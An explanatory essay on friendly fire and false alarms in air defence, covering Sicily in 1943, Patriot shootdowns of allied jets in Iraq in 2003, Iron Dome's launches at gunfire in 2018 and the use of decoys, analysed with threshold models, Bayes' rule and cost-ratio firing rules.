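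The first flight is the best evidence for Tedder's view. Its planes flew the same route past the same tense gunners, and nobody near the beachhead fired at them. The shooting became general only after a single machine gun had started. But the first flight was a small part of the force, and some ships north of Malta had already fired on a few of the transports with no earlier fire to copy. Both men were probably partly right, in that the raid had made every crew readier to shoot and the first gun then prompted them to fire.

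*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes how this kind of spread can work. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before that person will. The paper uses the example of a crowd on the edge of a riot, but the same reasoning applies to shooters deciding whether to fire.

Suppose 100 gunners can all see one another's fire, and each starts firing once a certain number of others are firing. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the gunner with threshold 0 fires unprompted, which prompts the gunner with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are firing. If a gunner with threshold 2 replaces the one with threshold 1, the first gunner still fires but nobody joins in, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

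To write this as a formula, let n(t) be the number of gunners firing at step t, and let F(n) be the number whose threshold is n or less. Then:

n(t + 1) = F(n(t))

The firing stops spreading when F(n) = n. In the original group, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2 and F(2) is 3, so the number of shooters firing rises at every step until it reaches 100. After the replacement, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the number stays at 1.

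The simpler model, in which each mistaken unit leads an average of m others to copy it, leaves out these differences between people. One group of gunners can hold its fire while another with almost the same average readiness to fire starts shooting. If one group held its fire in an exercise, that would therefore be weak evidence that a similar group would do the same.

The example is unusually sensitive to a single replacement because it has only one gunner at each threshold. With two gunners at each threshold from 0 to 49, replacing one would change nothing. Commanders would have to raise the thresholds of all four gunners at 1 and 2 to confine the firing to the first two guns. The crowded beachhead in Sicily was probably more like this second case. The destroyer *Jeffers* held its fire that night, which its captain attributed to a young officer who had drilled the crew in aircraft recognition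 every day for a month. That meant one fewer ship firing at the transports, but nervous crews still had plenty of others to copy.

Gunners also copy each other for a different reason from rioters. In Granovetter's account, joining a riot is safer when the crowd is larger because each person is less likely to be arrested. Gunners treat other guns firing as evidence that the aircraft is hostile. This is closer to Granovetter's remarks on rumours, which some people believe the first time they hear them and others believe only after hearing them from several people. But if fifty gunners all fired because one nervous gunner did, their fire is no better evidence than the first gunner's, just as a hundred alarms set off by one fault are no better evidence than one alarm.

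Nobody measured the thresholds of the gunners in Sicily, so the model can explain how the fire might have spread but cannot prove that it spread that way. It does undermine the claim by General Dwight Eisenhower, the theatre commander, that only "inexcusable carelessness and negligence" could have caused the incident. Granovetter warns against judging individuals by the size of what their group does, because changing one person can make the difference between a broken window and a riot. The investigators eventually blamed inexperience and poor coordination, and the army disciplined no one.

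### Stopping the first shot

If fire spreads by copying, commanders can try to prevent the first shot or make other gunners less willing to follow it. The investigators recommended a corridor ten miles wide and a complete ban on firing along the route during a drop. The Allies tried the ban two months later at Salerno, on the Italian mainland. General Mark Clark ordered every anti-aircraft gun to stay silent from 9 pm until he said otherwise, and sent officers to tell the units in person. The 504th jumped shortly before midnight, and no friendly guns fired at it, according to HistoryNet.

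A firing ban also leaves troops and ships unable to shoot at a real raid. Clark could accept that risk for part of one night, but the Normandy landings of June 1944 would bring thousands of aircraft over the fleet for days. A study concluded that so many aircraft would overwhelm the IFF system. The Allies therefore painted *invasion stripes* on their aircraft so that gunners and pilots could recognise them by eye. These were five alternating white and black bands on each wing and around the fuselage, 18 to 24 inches wide according to Stars and Stripes. Another HistoryNet article says that planners had already considered white stripes on Spitfires for the Dieppe raid of 1942, but did not use them.

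The stripes gave each gunner a reason to hold fire that did not depend on what the next gun was doing, but anyone with paint could copy them. Historic Wings (2013), an aviation-history site, says that the planners made the scheme secret after one of them realised that the Germans might paint stripes on their own aircraft. Troop-carrier units received the order to paint only on 3 June, and fighter and bomber units on 4 June, for a landing on 6 June. To exploit the stripes, the Germans would have had to notice them, work out what they meant, paint their own aircraft and warn their own gunners not to shoot at striped planes. The stripes only had to be reliable for the first few days, when the sky over the fleet was most crowded.

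An occasional German aircraft might have got through with copied stripes, but most aircraft over the landings were Allied, so preventing false positives was worth that risk.

Historic Wings describes the rule for gunners as simply to fire on anything without stripes. This created a risk of mass false positives, because a squadron that had missed the order to paint them would have looked hostile to every gun crew it passed. In practice the rule needed exceptions, since the Allies left their four-engined heavy bombers without stripes. The Germans had few aircraft that gunners could confuse with those bombers.

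On the night of the landings, the ships held their fire as the transport planes passed. Rear Admiral Alan Kirk, who commanded the American naval force, credited "careful briefing and good discipline". The planes also had a ten-mile corridor, and the ships' crews knew the exact route. That night is poor evidence of how well the painted stripes worked on their own, since they are hard to see in the dark. A month later the Allies ordered crews to remove the stripes from the upper surfaces of their aircraft, because they made planes parked at forward airfields easy to spot from the air.

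## The Patriot missile system in Iraq, 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. Between those two losses, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the pilot's aircraft. Unlike the gunners in Sicily in 1943, the Patriot crews had a computer to identify aircraft for them. Far fewer people died than in Sicily, but investigators left a much fuller account of how each mistake happened.

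A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, directs several batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the system's performance, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. In both shootdowns the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

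### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, an RAF Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile struck it at just under 18,000 feet and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired. The Ministry of Defence found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were "very broad", because they covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. A jet coming in to land could match them. A correct encrypted reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado sent none.

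According to the British inquiry, the Tornado's IFF most likely failed because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. If the IFF failed early, the aircraft flew most of its route without answering challenges and was shot down only when it also descended towards a battery. There were procedures for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure.

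The battery had few other ways to identify the aircraft. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought the missing equipment might also explain why the battery had no codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. It listed the lack of codes as a contributory factor, but they would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled both modes. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, writes that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

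The crew had about a minute to decide according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two estimates may count from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the computer labelled it a threat. Either way, a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry expected the computer to reclassify it as its flight path changed. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

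US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, found no negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command concluded the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed, but counted those rules among the causes because they did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

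The criteria were part of Patriot's software, so any battery that used them could have made the same mistake about another silent aircraft on a similar path. The main protection was that few aircraft were likely to be silent and descending towards a battery at the same time. An outage affecting many aircraft at once could have removed that protection. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, earlier tests and exercises had overloaded aircraft transponders with challenges. Adding batteries to a crowded area could therefore make it harder for every battery to get a reply. The British inquiry, however, attributed the Tornado's silence to a fault in the aircraft's own equipment.

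### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody, according to a Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with the unit, said he saw a flash of white light and, like the soldiers nearby, thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

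Government Executive adds that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. The Defense Science Board mentions neither detail and says only that the American pilot fired on what appeared to be an enemy missile site. If Government Executive is right, nobody was there to stop the battery from firing automatically, and it is unclear why it did not fire first. Its launchers may have been on standby, a precaution commanders introduced at some point after the Tornado's loss.

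In this case, one false positive led to another. The battery treated the jet as hostile and locked on, and the pilot concluded from the lock that the battery was hostile. Any other pilot who received that warning might have concluded the same. The battery's mistake also led to a real anti-radiation missile attack, which the other Patriot crew had wrongly believed it was facing the day before.

### The F/A-18

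Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over central Iraq. Patriot missiles hit one of them near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

By then, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. When the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare to fire.

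The batteries were in automatic mode, which needs no approval to fire, so only the standby setting was preventing a launch. When the order took the launchers off standby, the first available one fired. In semi-automatic mode, firing would still have required approval. Hawley says the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The order did not specify a target either. If several false missiles had been on the screen, readying the launchers would presumably have allowed the system to fire at all of them. The precaution let commanders double-check the decision to ready the launchers, but not each track.

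Central Command described the order differently. In a summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives an account closer to Hawley's, in which an officer set off an automatic launch by telling the battery to bring its launchers up. Riggs had left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources. They said the Tornado appeared on the screen as a cruise missile, but according to the official findings it appeared as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley had studied the Army's investigation, however, and the two accounts agree on the key wording of the order.

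The accounts also differ on what the system detected. Central Command said that operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that the missile track was false and that nothing was at its position. The Patriot interceptor, a PAC-3, is built to strike its target directly and uses its own radar seeker near the end of its flight. It searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at MIT, saw this as a separate defect. He thought the seeker should have searched only a small area and should not have changed course to follow an object on a very different path.

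### How two radars could create a missile

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol proposes how interference could create such a track and explains how a real jet could also produce a track of a missile that did not exist.

A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If the echo returns after a time t, the object is at a distance of ct ÷ 2, where c is the speed of light. Now suppose that a second radar of the same type is working nearby. Its pulses also bounce off the aircraft, and some reach the first radar, which may treat them as its own. If one arrives a time d after the true echo, the first radar shows a second object farther away than the aircraft, by:

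extra distance = cd ÷ 2

Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels about 30 kilometres in that time, so the false object, or ghost, appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. It lies along the same line of sight, and since the radar is pointed upwards, it also appears higher. When the aircraft crosses the sky, the ghost covers a longer arc in the same time, so it appears to move faster. Postol calculated that at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

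This is a guess, as the title indicates, but other evidence makes interference plausible. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes a history of the campaign by the Army command responsible for Patriot. The command said that electronic signals had interfered with one another and that this could have contributed to the F/A-18's loss. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together.

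False missile tracks had also appeared before the invasion. Riggs was in a Patriot command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had the same problem, but nobody passed its experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

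### Whether the batteries' agreement was evidence

Two batteries and the command post all reported a missile before the F/A-18 was lost. According to the Central Command summary in The Washington Post, the first battery notified the command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Riggs's sources say the symbol on the second battery's screen showed that several batteries were tracking the object.

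These three observations were not independent. The command post had no radar of its own and relied on what the batteries sent it, and the two batteries used the same type of radar and covered the same part of the sky. If Postol is right, using a second Patriot radar as a check made the error possible, because the ghost could appear only when two radars were operating near each other.

However, Postol's theory does not fully explain the agreement. A ghost appears on the line of sight of the radar that displays it, so two batteries in different places would usually display ghosts in different places. The system may have treated two tracks that did not quite match as one missile, or another fault may have affected both radars. It may be impossible to find out, because none of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to Riggs.

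The fault seems to have affected more than one aircraft. Riggs's sources said the other F/A-18 also began to appear as a ballistic missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That battery's officers had orders to fire, but they were farther back and had more time, so they held off to examine the flight data. The next day, according to the same sources, the battery that had shot down White's jet had 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. They later believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

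If this account is accurate, it is the closest that Patriot came to a mass false positive in Iraq. The computer made the mistake 15 times, and people prevented the shots because the system had just killed a friendly pilot. A crew that had seen the same 15 tracks two days earlier might well have fired. The official summaries do not mention the episode, and the account comes only from Riggs's unnamed sources.

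### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, during the 30-day campaign. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries and nine Patriot engagements with ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1. Adding the Tornado and the F/A-18 makes eleven engagements. The two errors therefore amount to about 18% of engagements, or about one per 20,500 sorties.

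| How to count the two wrong engagements | Rate |
|---|---|
| For each pairing of a battery with a sortie | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| For each friendly sortie | 1 in 20,500 |
| For each engagement | 2 in 11, or 18% |
| For each engagement with a supposed anti-radiation missile | 1 in 1 |

The first rate assumes that all 60 batteries could see every flight, which they could not. But the Defense Science Board also thought there were millions of possible observations, enough that even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody.

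Bayes' rule connects the second rate to the third. Suppose that each sortie counts as one harmless object and the nine missiles are the only threats. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and 2 of the 41,000 sorties, so the chance that an engagement was against a real missile is:

P(missile | engagement) = (9/41,009 × 1) ÷ [(9/41,009 × 1) + (41,000/41,009 × 2/41,000)] = 9/11, or about 82%

Iraq fired at least 23 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association, and Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Some were out of range or apparently posed no threat, but the Army did not explain every case. Including these 14 raises the base rate to 23 in 41,023 and lowers the share of missiles engaged to 9 in 23. The two changes cancel out, so the answer is still 82%.

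The same system would have looked much more accurate in a heavier attack. If Patriot had engaged 900 real missiles and still shot down two friendly jets, 99.8% of its engagements would have been correct. To reach 99% with only nine missiles, it would have needed to make no more than one wrong engagement in about 450,000 sorties, 22 times lower than its actual rate.

The estimate of one wrong engagement per 20,500 sorties is probably too low. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. If the sorties were spread evenly over the campaign, only about half took place while the batteries still had that authority, which puts the rate closer to one in 10,000. Two events are also too few to give a reliable rate, especially if one fault could have caused several more wrong engagements on the same day.

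Crews faced worse odds when a missile symbol first appeared. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Suppose there were 200 during the campaign, each from a different friendly sortie, along with the nine real missiles. Only 4% of the missile symbols would then have been real. If a second battery made the same number of errors independently, both would have misclassified about one sortie, and 90% of the missiles that both reported would have been real. But if half of the false tracks had a cause that affected both radars, about 100 would have appeared on both, and that share would have been only 8%. The crews' growing confidence on 2 April made sense only if the batteries' errors were independent.

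The Tornado resembled an anti-radiation missile, a threat with an even lower base rate. These missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the newspaper that any aircraft over Iraq was "almost by definition" American or British. The Patriot crew could not have been sure of that on the third night of the war, but their commanders could have set much narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile.

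### How the Army came to rely on automatic mode

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and was not surprised by the shootdowns. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers had included the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Hawley's early studies suggested that this logic was too brittle to use against aircraft.

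The 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, made the Army more confident. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but MIT Technology Review reports that a congressional investigation later found no more than four successes out of 47. There were warning signs in that war too. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, and the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* mentions a "flurry" of false Patriot targets in the early days.

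Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992 and urged the Army to be careful, but the Army instead reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley recalls that after the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the investigating team said the paper had predicted everything. The test record supports the general claim. A series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach the training courses. Many crews therefore went to Iraq believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

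In a 2004 email, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Their training did little to prepare them for exceptions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive reports that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, so they had become worse at tracking aircraft.

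Hawley therefore objected when the board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias and argued that the crews had done what the Army taught them to do. The Washington Post reported that Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

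The strongest evidence for the reprimand is that the battery farther south checked its data and held fire. Riggs's sources said that the battery near Karbala could also have checked the target's speed, but its missiles launched before anyone did. However, the officers in the south had more time and did not believe they were about to be hit. If the track near Karbala was one of the ghost tracks Postol described, its speed might still have looked right for a missile. Hawley seems to have the better case, particularly because the director had not meant to order a launch.

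The Defense Science Board took a more favourable view of the system as a whole, calling Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". It judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that all nine succeeded. Some of these missiles had short flights. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range rocket.

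The Defense Science Board also said that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design and operators who trusted the software. It criticized this approach as unsuited to the 2003 war, in which Iraq fired few missiles and the batteries spent almost all their time surrounded by friendly aircraft. Hawley accepts the need for automation in a large attack, and warns that operators who trust it too little can also cause a failure.

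The Defense Science Board and Hawley disagree more about how easily people can supervise automatic mode than about the mode itself. The Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley supports that too, but doubts that people can reliably watch a mostly correct machine for hours and then step in within seconds. Hawley regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice, even if the rules require a person to be in charge.

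The nine successful engagements showed that Patriot could hit a small number of relatively slow missiles arriving over several weeks, but they do not settle this disagreement. Iraq never launched a mass attack, so nobody learned whether the automatic design would have coped with one or how many friendly aircraft it would have shot down in the process.

### What changed afterwards

The first change was that the Air Force began approving every Patriot shot itself. This prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so Hawley thinks the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017, when Hawley wrote about it.

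The British inquiry made recommendations for the aircraft as well as the battery. The RAF commander who reviewed them wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check after take-off and the Tornado's cockpit warning to work for every type of IFF failure. The U.S. Army added satellite radio to its battalion command posts, which improved their contact with higher headquarters. It also changed the software that classified objects and matched tracks from different sensors, and began training crews on incidents like those in Iraq and teaching them how to question the computer's classifications.

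The Army then tested replacing the two soldiers in a van with a larger command post that would make firing decisions with a fuller picture of the airspace. During the trial in 2006, Hawley found that simulated fratricides, dropped tracks and lost network connections like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software. But the request to release the software reported that all was well with the system and largely ignored these problems.

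Hawley acknowledged in 2017 that the Army had accepted the most important lesson, that Patriot can be wrong. But training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Crews in tests still made the same kinds of mistakes when events departed from the script. Better software might reduce the number of false tracks, but it would not help a crew recognise one it had never practised against.

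DOT&E's report for 2016 listed reducing false tracks among the aims of a new version of Patriot, along with better identification of friendly aircraft. The Army was also developing a network that combines data from several radars. In an August 2019 test, DOT&E reports, operators used two Sentinel radars to build a single composite track of a mock cruise missile that was beyond the range of the Patriot radar. Because Sentinel is a different type of radar, it may not make the same errors as Patriot. But if several batteries fire on the basis of one composite track, they will share any error in it.

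## Defences set off by gunfire and by decoys

The false missile tracks in Iraq in 2003 probably came from interference between Patriot radars. A defence can also misclassify real objects in the air. In 2018 machine-gun bullets set off Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down short-range rockets, apparently by accident. In Lebanon in 1982 and Iraq in 1991, attackers sent *decoys*, unmanned aircraft meant to look like a real attack, to make the defence respond.

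### Iron Dome, 25 March 2018

Shortly before midnight one Sunday in 2018, Israel's Iron Dome classified machine-gun fire as rockets heading for Zikim, an Israeli community near the Gaza border. It launched several salvos of interceptors, although Hamas, which ruled Gaza, had fired no rockets at Israel. Hamas had begun a large military exercise that day. Arab News' *Israeli interceptors deployed against machine gun fire, not rockets* (2018) reports that its fighters set off explosions and test-fired rockets into the sea, and that gunfire was heard across the territory.

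Most reports put the number of interceptors at about ten. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* counts salvos of five, three and four in residents' videos, which makes twelve, though its headline says 11. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, puts the number at approximately 20. The videos may have missed a salvo, but ten to twelve fits most of the evidence. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, prices the interceptors at around $50,000 each. Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, also counts ten but prices them at $100,000 each, so estimates of the total cost run from $500,000 to $1 million.

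Sirens sounded in the city of Sderot and two neighbouring districts, and thousands of people ran for shelter. An Israeli tank shelled two Hamas observation posts. Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, says reports of the shelling came about two hours after the launches, but does not say when the tank fired. Residents of Beit Hanoun, in northern Gaza, told Arab News that a tank fired two shells at about the same time as the launches and hurt nobody. If they were right, the tank crew may have been responding to what still looked like a rocket attack. Gross describes the shelling as retaliation for the false alarm, and suggests the army may have believed Hamas had aimed its exercise fire at Israel.

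The army had more than two years' warning that gunfire could set off Iron Dome. In November 2015 a battery at Ashkelon fired one interceptor in response to gunfire inside Gaza, and the missile exploded in midair without a target. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) says that recent upgrades had made the system highly sensitive.

Another false launch followed on 11 October 2018. The Jerusalem Post quotes the army as blaming an "incorrect identification" but doesn't say what the system had misidentified. TPS's *IDF says no rockets launched from Gaza* (2018) reports that one interceptor was fired. A year later, troops fired at least two interceptors at a pair of rockets that were apparently heading out to sea, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF troops unnecessarily launch Iron Dome interceptor missiles in false alarm* (2019).

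### The commander's explanation

Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, told reporters the day after the March launches, "There was system oversensitivity, and we had five seconds to decide," according to Zitun's report. The range was five kilometres, and the bullets followed a ballistic path, as a rocket would. Haimovich said he did not care at that moment whether the object was a mortar round, a rocket or heavy machine-gun fire.

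He also insisted that there had been no human or technical error. According to Ahronheim, the army had raised the system's sensitivity because it expected demonstrations in Gaza over the following weeks, and Haimovich thought the battery commander had made the right decision. The Jewish Press quotes him as saying that the system "was and is over-sensitive", in line with the army's periodic assessments of the situation.

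This is a fair defence of the crew. If a battery commander approved the launches, Iron Dome was in semi-automatic mode, but five seconds gave the commander little time to question the classification. It is a weaker defence of the people in the army who chose the setting, because they made the system more sensitive for a period that included a live-fire exercise. Far more harmless projectiles than usual were in the air during the exercise, so the base rate of real threats among the objects on the radar had probably fallen.

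The War Zone calls the explanation "a bit odd" and suggests that the army may have kept quiet about another cause to avoid revealing a weakness. It also notes that Iron Dome usually fires at least two interceptors at each target. If it did so here, ten to twelve interceptors would mean no more than five or six false tracks, all from the same gunfire, which would make the incident a small mass false positive.

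### The odds at which firing is worthwhile

Haimovich said his forces took no chances if there was "even the slightest potential" of harm to civilians or property, and that money played no part in the decision.

Let p be the probability that an object is a threat. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the loss from firing at a harmless object. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to hold fire against a real threat than to shoot at it. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Firing is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

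p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

The left side is the odds that the object is a threat. The defender should fire when those odds exceed F ÷ M, the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. As a probability, the threshold is F ÷ (F + M).

Suppose a rocket that reached Zikim would do $10 million of harm on average, counting deaths, injuries and damage to buildings. Two interceptors together cost $100,000 and have a 90% chance of stopping it, the success rate usually claimed for Iron Dome. Firing at a real rocket then prevents $9 million of harm on average, and M is $8.9 million after subtracting the price of the interceptors. If the object is a stream of bullets, the defender loses only the interceptors, so F is $100,000. Firing is worthwhile if the odds that the object is a rocket exceed 1 to 89, a probability of about 1.1%.

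| What a false alarm costs | F | M | Fire above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interceptors at $50,000 each | $0.1 million | $8.9 million | 1.1% |
| Two interceptors at $100,000 each | $0.2 million | $8.8 million | 2.2% |
| Two at $50,000, plus $400,000 for disruption and lost trust in sirens | $0.5 million | $8.9 million | 5.3% |
| Two at $50,000, plus a friendly aircraft and its crew, valued at $100 million | $100.1 million | $8.9 million | 92% |

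Doubling the price of an interceptor only raises the threshold from 1.1% to 2.2%, so Haimovich could reasonably ignore the price when a rocket seemed to be heading for a community. The rule also explains why Iron Dome lets rockets fall on open ground. If a rocket would do less than about $111,000 of harm, firing the interceptors costs more than the harm they would prevent, even if the rocket is certainly real.

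If the only alternative to a rocket is a friendly crewed jet, the defender needs to be 92% sure that the object is a rocket before firing, instead of 1.1%. Even a small chance of a jet can change the decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the object is a rocket, a 45% chance that it is nothing important and a 5% chance that it is a friendly jet. Weighted by these probabilities, firing would save $4.45 million in the rocket case and cost $5.05 million in the other two combined, so the defender should hold fire.

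These figures are invented. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs, so any consistent valuation can be used, though people will disagree about how to value a life or whether to put a price on it at all. A low threshold is defensible when a miss would be catastrophic, as with the aircraft carrier described earlier, or when nobody is aboard the target. A low threshold was much harder to defend over Iraq in 2003, where nearly every aircraft was friendly.

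The price of an interceptor also understates its value when supplies are short. Ahronheim reports that an Iron Dome battery has three or four launchers with 20 interceptors each. Firing two at each target, it would run out after 30 to 40 false tracks. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the battery will need its next two interceptors for another equally dangerous rocket before it can reload. Firing them now gives up 30% of the benefit of stopping a rocket, so the crew should fire only if the current object has more than a 30% chance of being a real rocket.

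Haimovich seems to have reasoned in the same way. He told reporters that in quiet times he would intercept threats that he would let through in an emergency, and that he did not fear running out of interceptors. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* says that in March 2026 Israel's choice between interceptor systems was largely automated, under a policy based partly on stockpiles. Officials said that money was not the main concern.

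### Decoys over Lebanon and Iraq

Nobody seems to have used the gunfire of March 2018 to cover an attack. Attackers who use decoys choose when to set off the defences, so they can wait until the defender is weakest.

On 9 June 1982, Israel attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988) reconstructs the attack from open sources because Israel had not declassified the details. Israeli reconnaissance drones had long flown over the valley, and Syrian crews often switched on their radars, which let the drones record the frequencies. On the day of the attack, Israel sent decoys that looked like attacking aircraft on radar, and the Syrians fired most of their available missiles at them. Once the radars were on and the batteries were reloading, Israel began jamming and shelling the sites, and its aircraft fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars.

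Clary says that Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 sites in ten minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which draws on an interview with David Ivry, the Israeli air force's commander at the time, says that it destroyed all 19 within two hours. Both accounts say that no attacking aircraft was lost. The magazine says that the drones went in first to make the Syrians turn on their radars, but does not mention the missiles the Syrians wasted. Either the active radars or the wasted missiles would have helped the attackers.

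Ivry also said that just before the attack, the Syrians ordered their own fighters to land so that the missile crews would have "a free-fire zone to shoot anybody who flies". This made the Syrians readier to fire, because it removed the risk of fratricide. A false alarm still did much more harm than the loss of one missile, since each launch used up ammunition and kept on a radar that Israel could then attack. If the defender counts only the missile in F, the threshold rule wrongly favours firing at almost anything.

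The US Air Force used the same approach in Iraq in 1991. It converted 44 target drones into decoys, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*. *BQM-74*, on the hobby site dstorm.eu, says crews successfully launched 37 of them to support the second wave of attacks at the start of the air war. Iraqi aircraft intercepted three, but the others reached their targets, and some circled Baghdad for up to 20 minutes. When Iraqi radars searched for the drones, allied aircraft fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Van Geffen (2021) likewise describes the drones as a way to create false targets and help the crews who hunted radars.

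The Iraqis then became reluctant to use their radars. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) quotes a trade magazine's report that they fired missiles with the radars off when allied aircraft were near. This protected the radars but made the missiles much less likely to hit anything. The Syrians had also fired without radar guidance late in the 1982 attack, with no more success.

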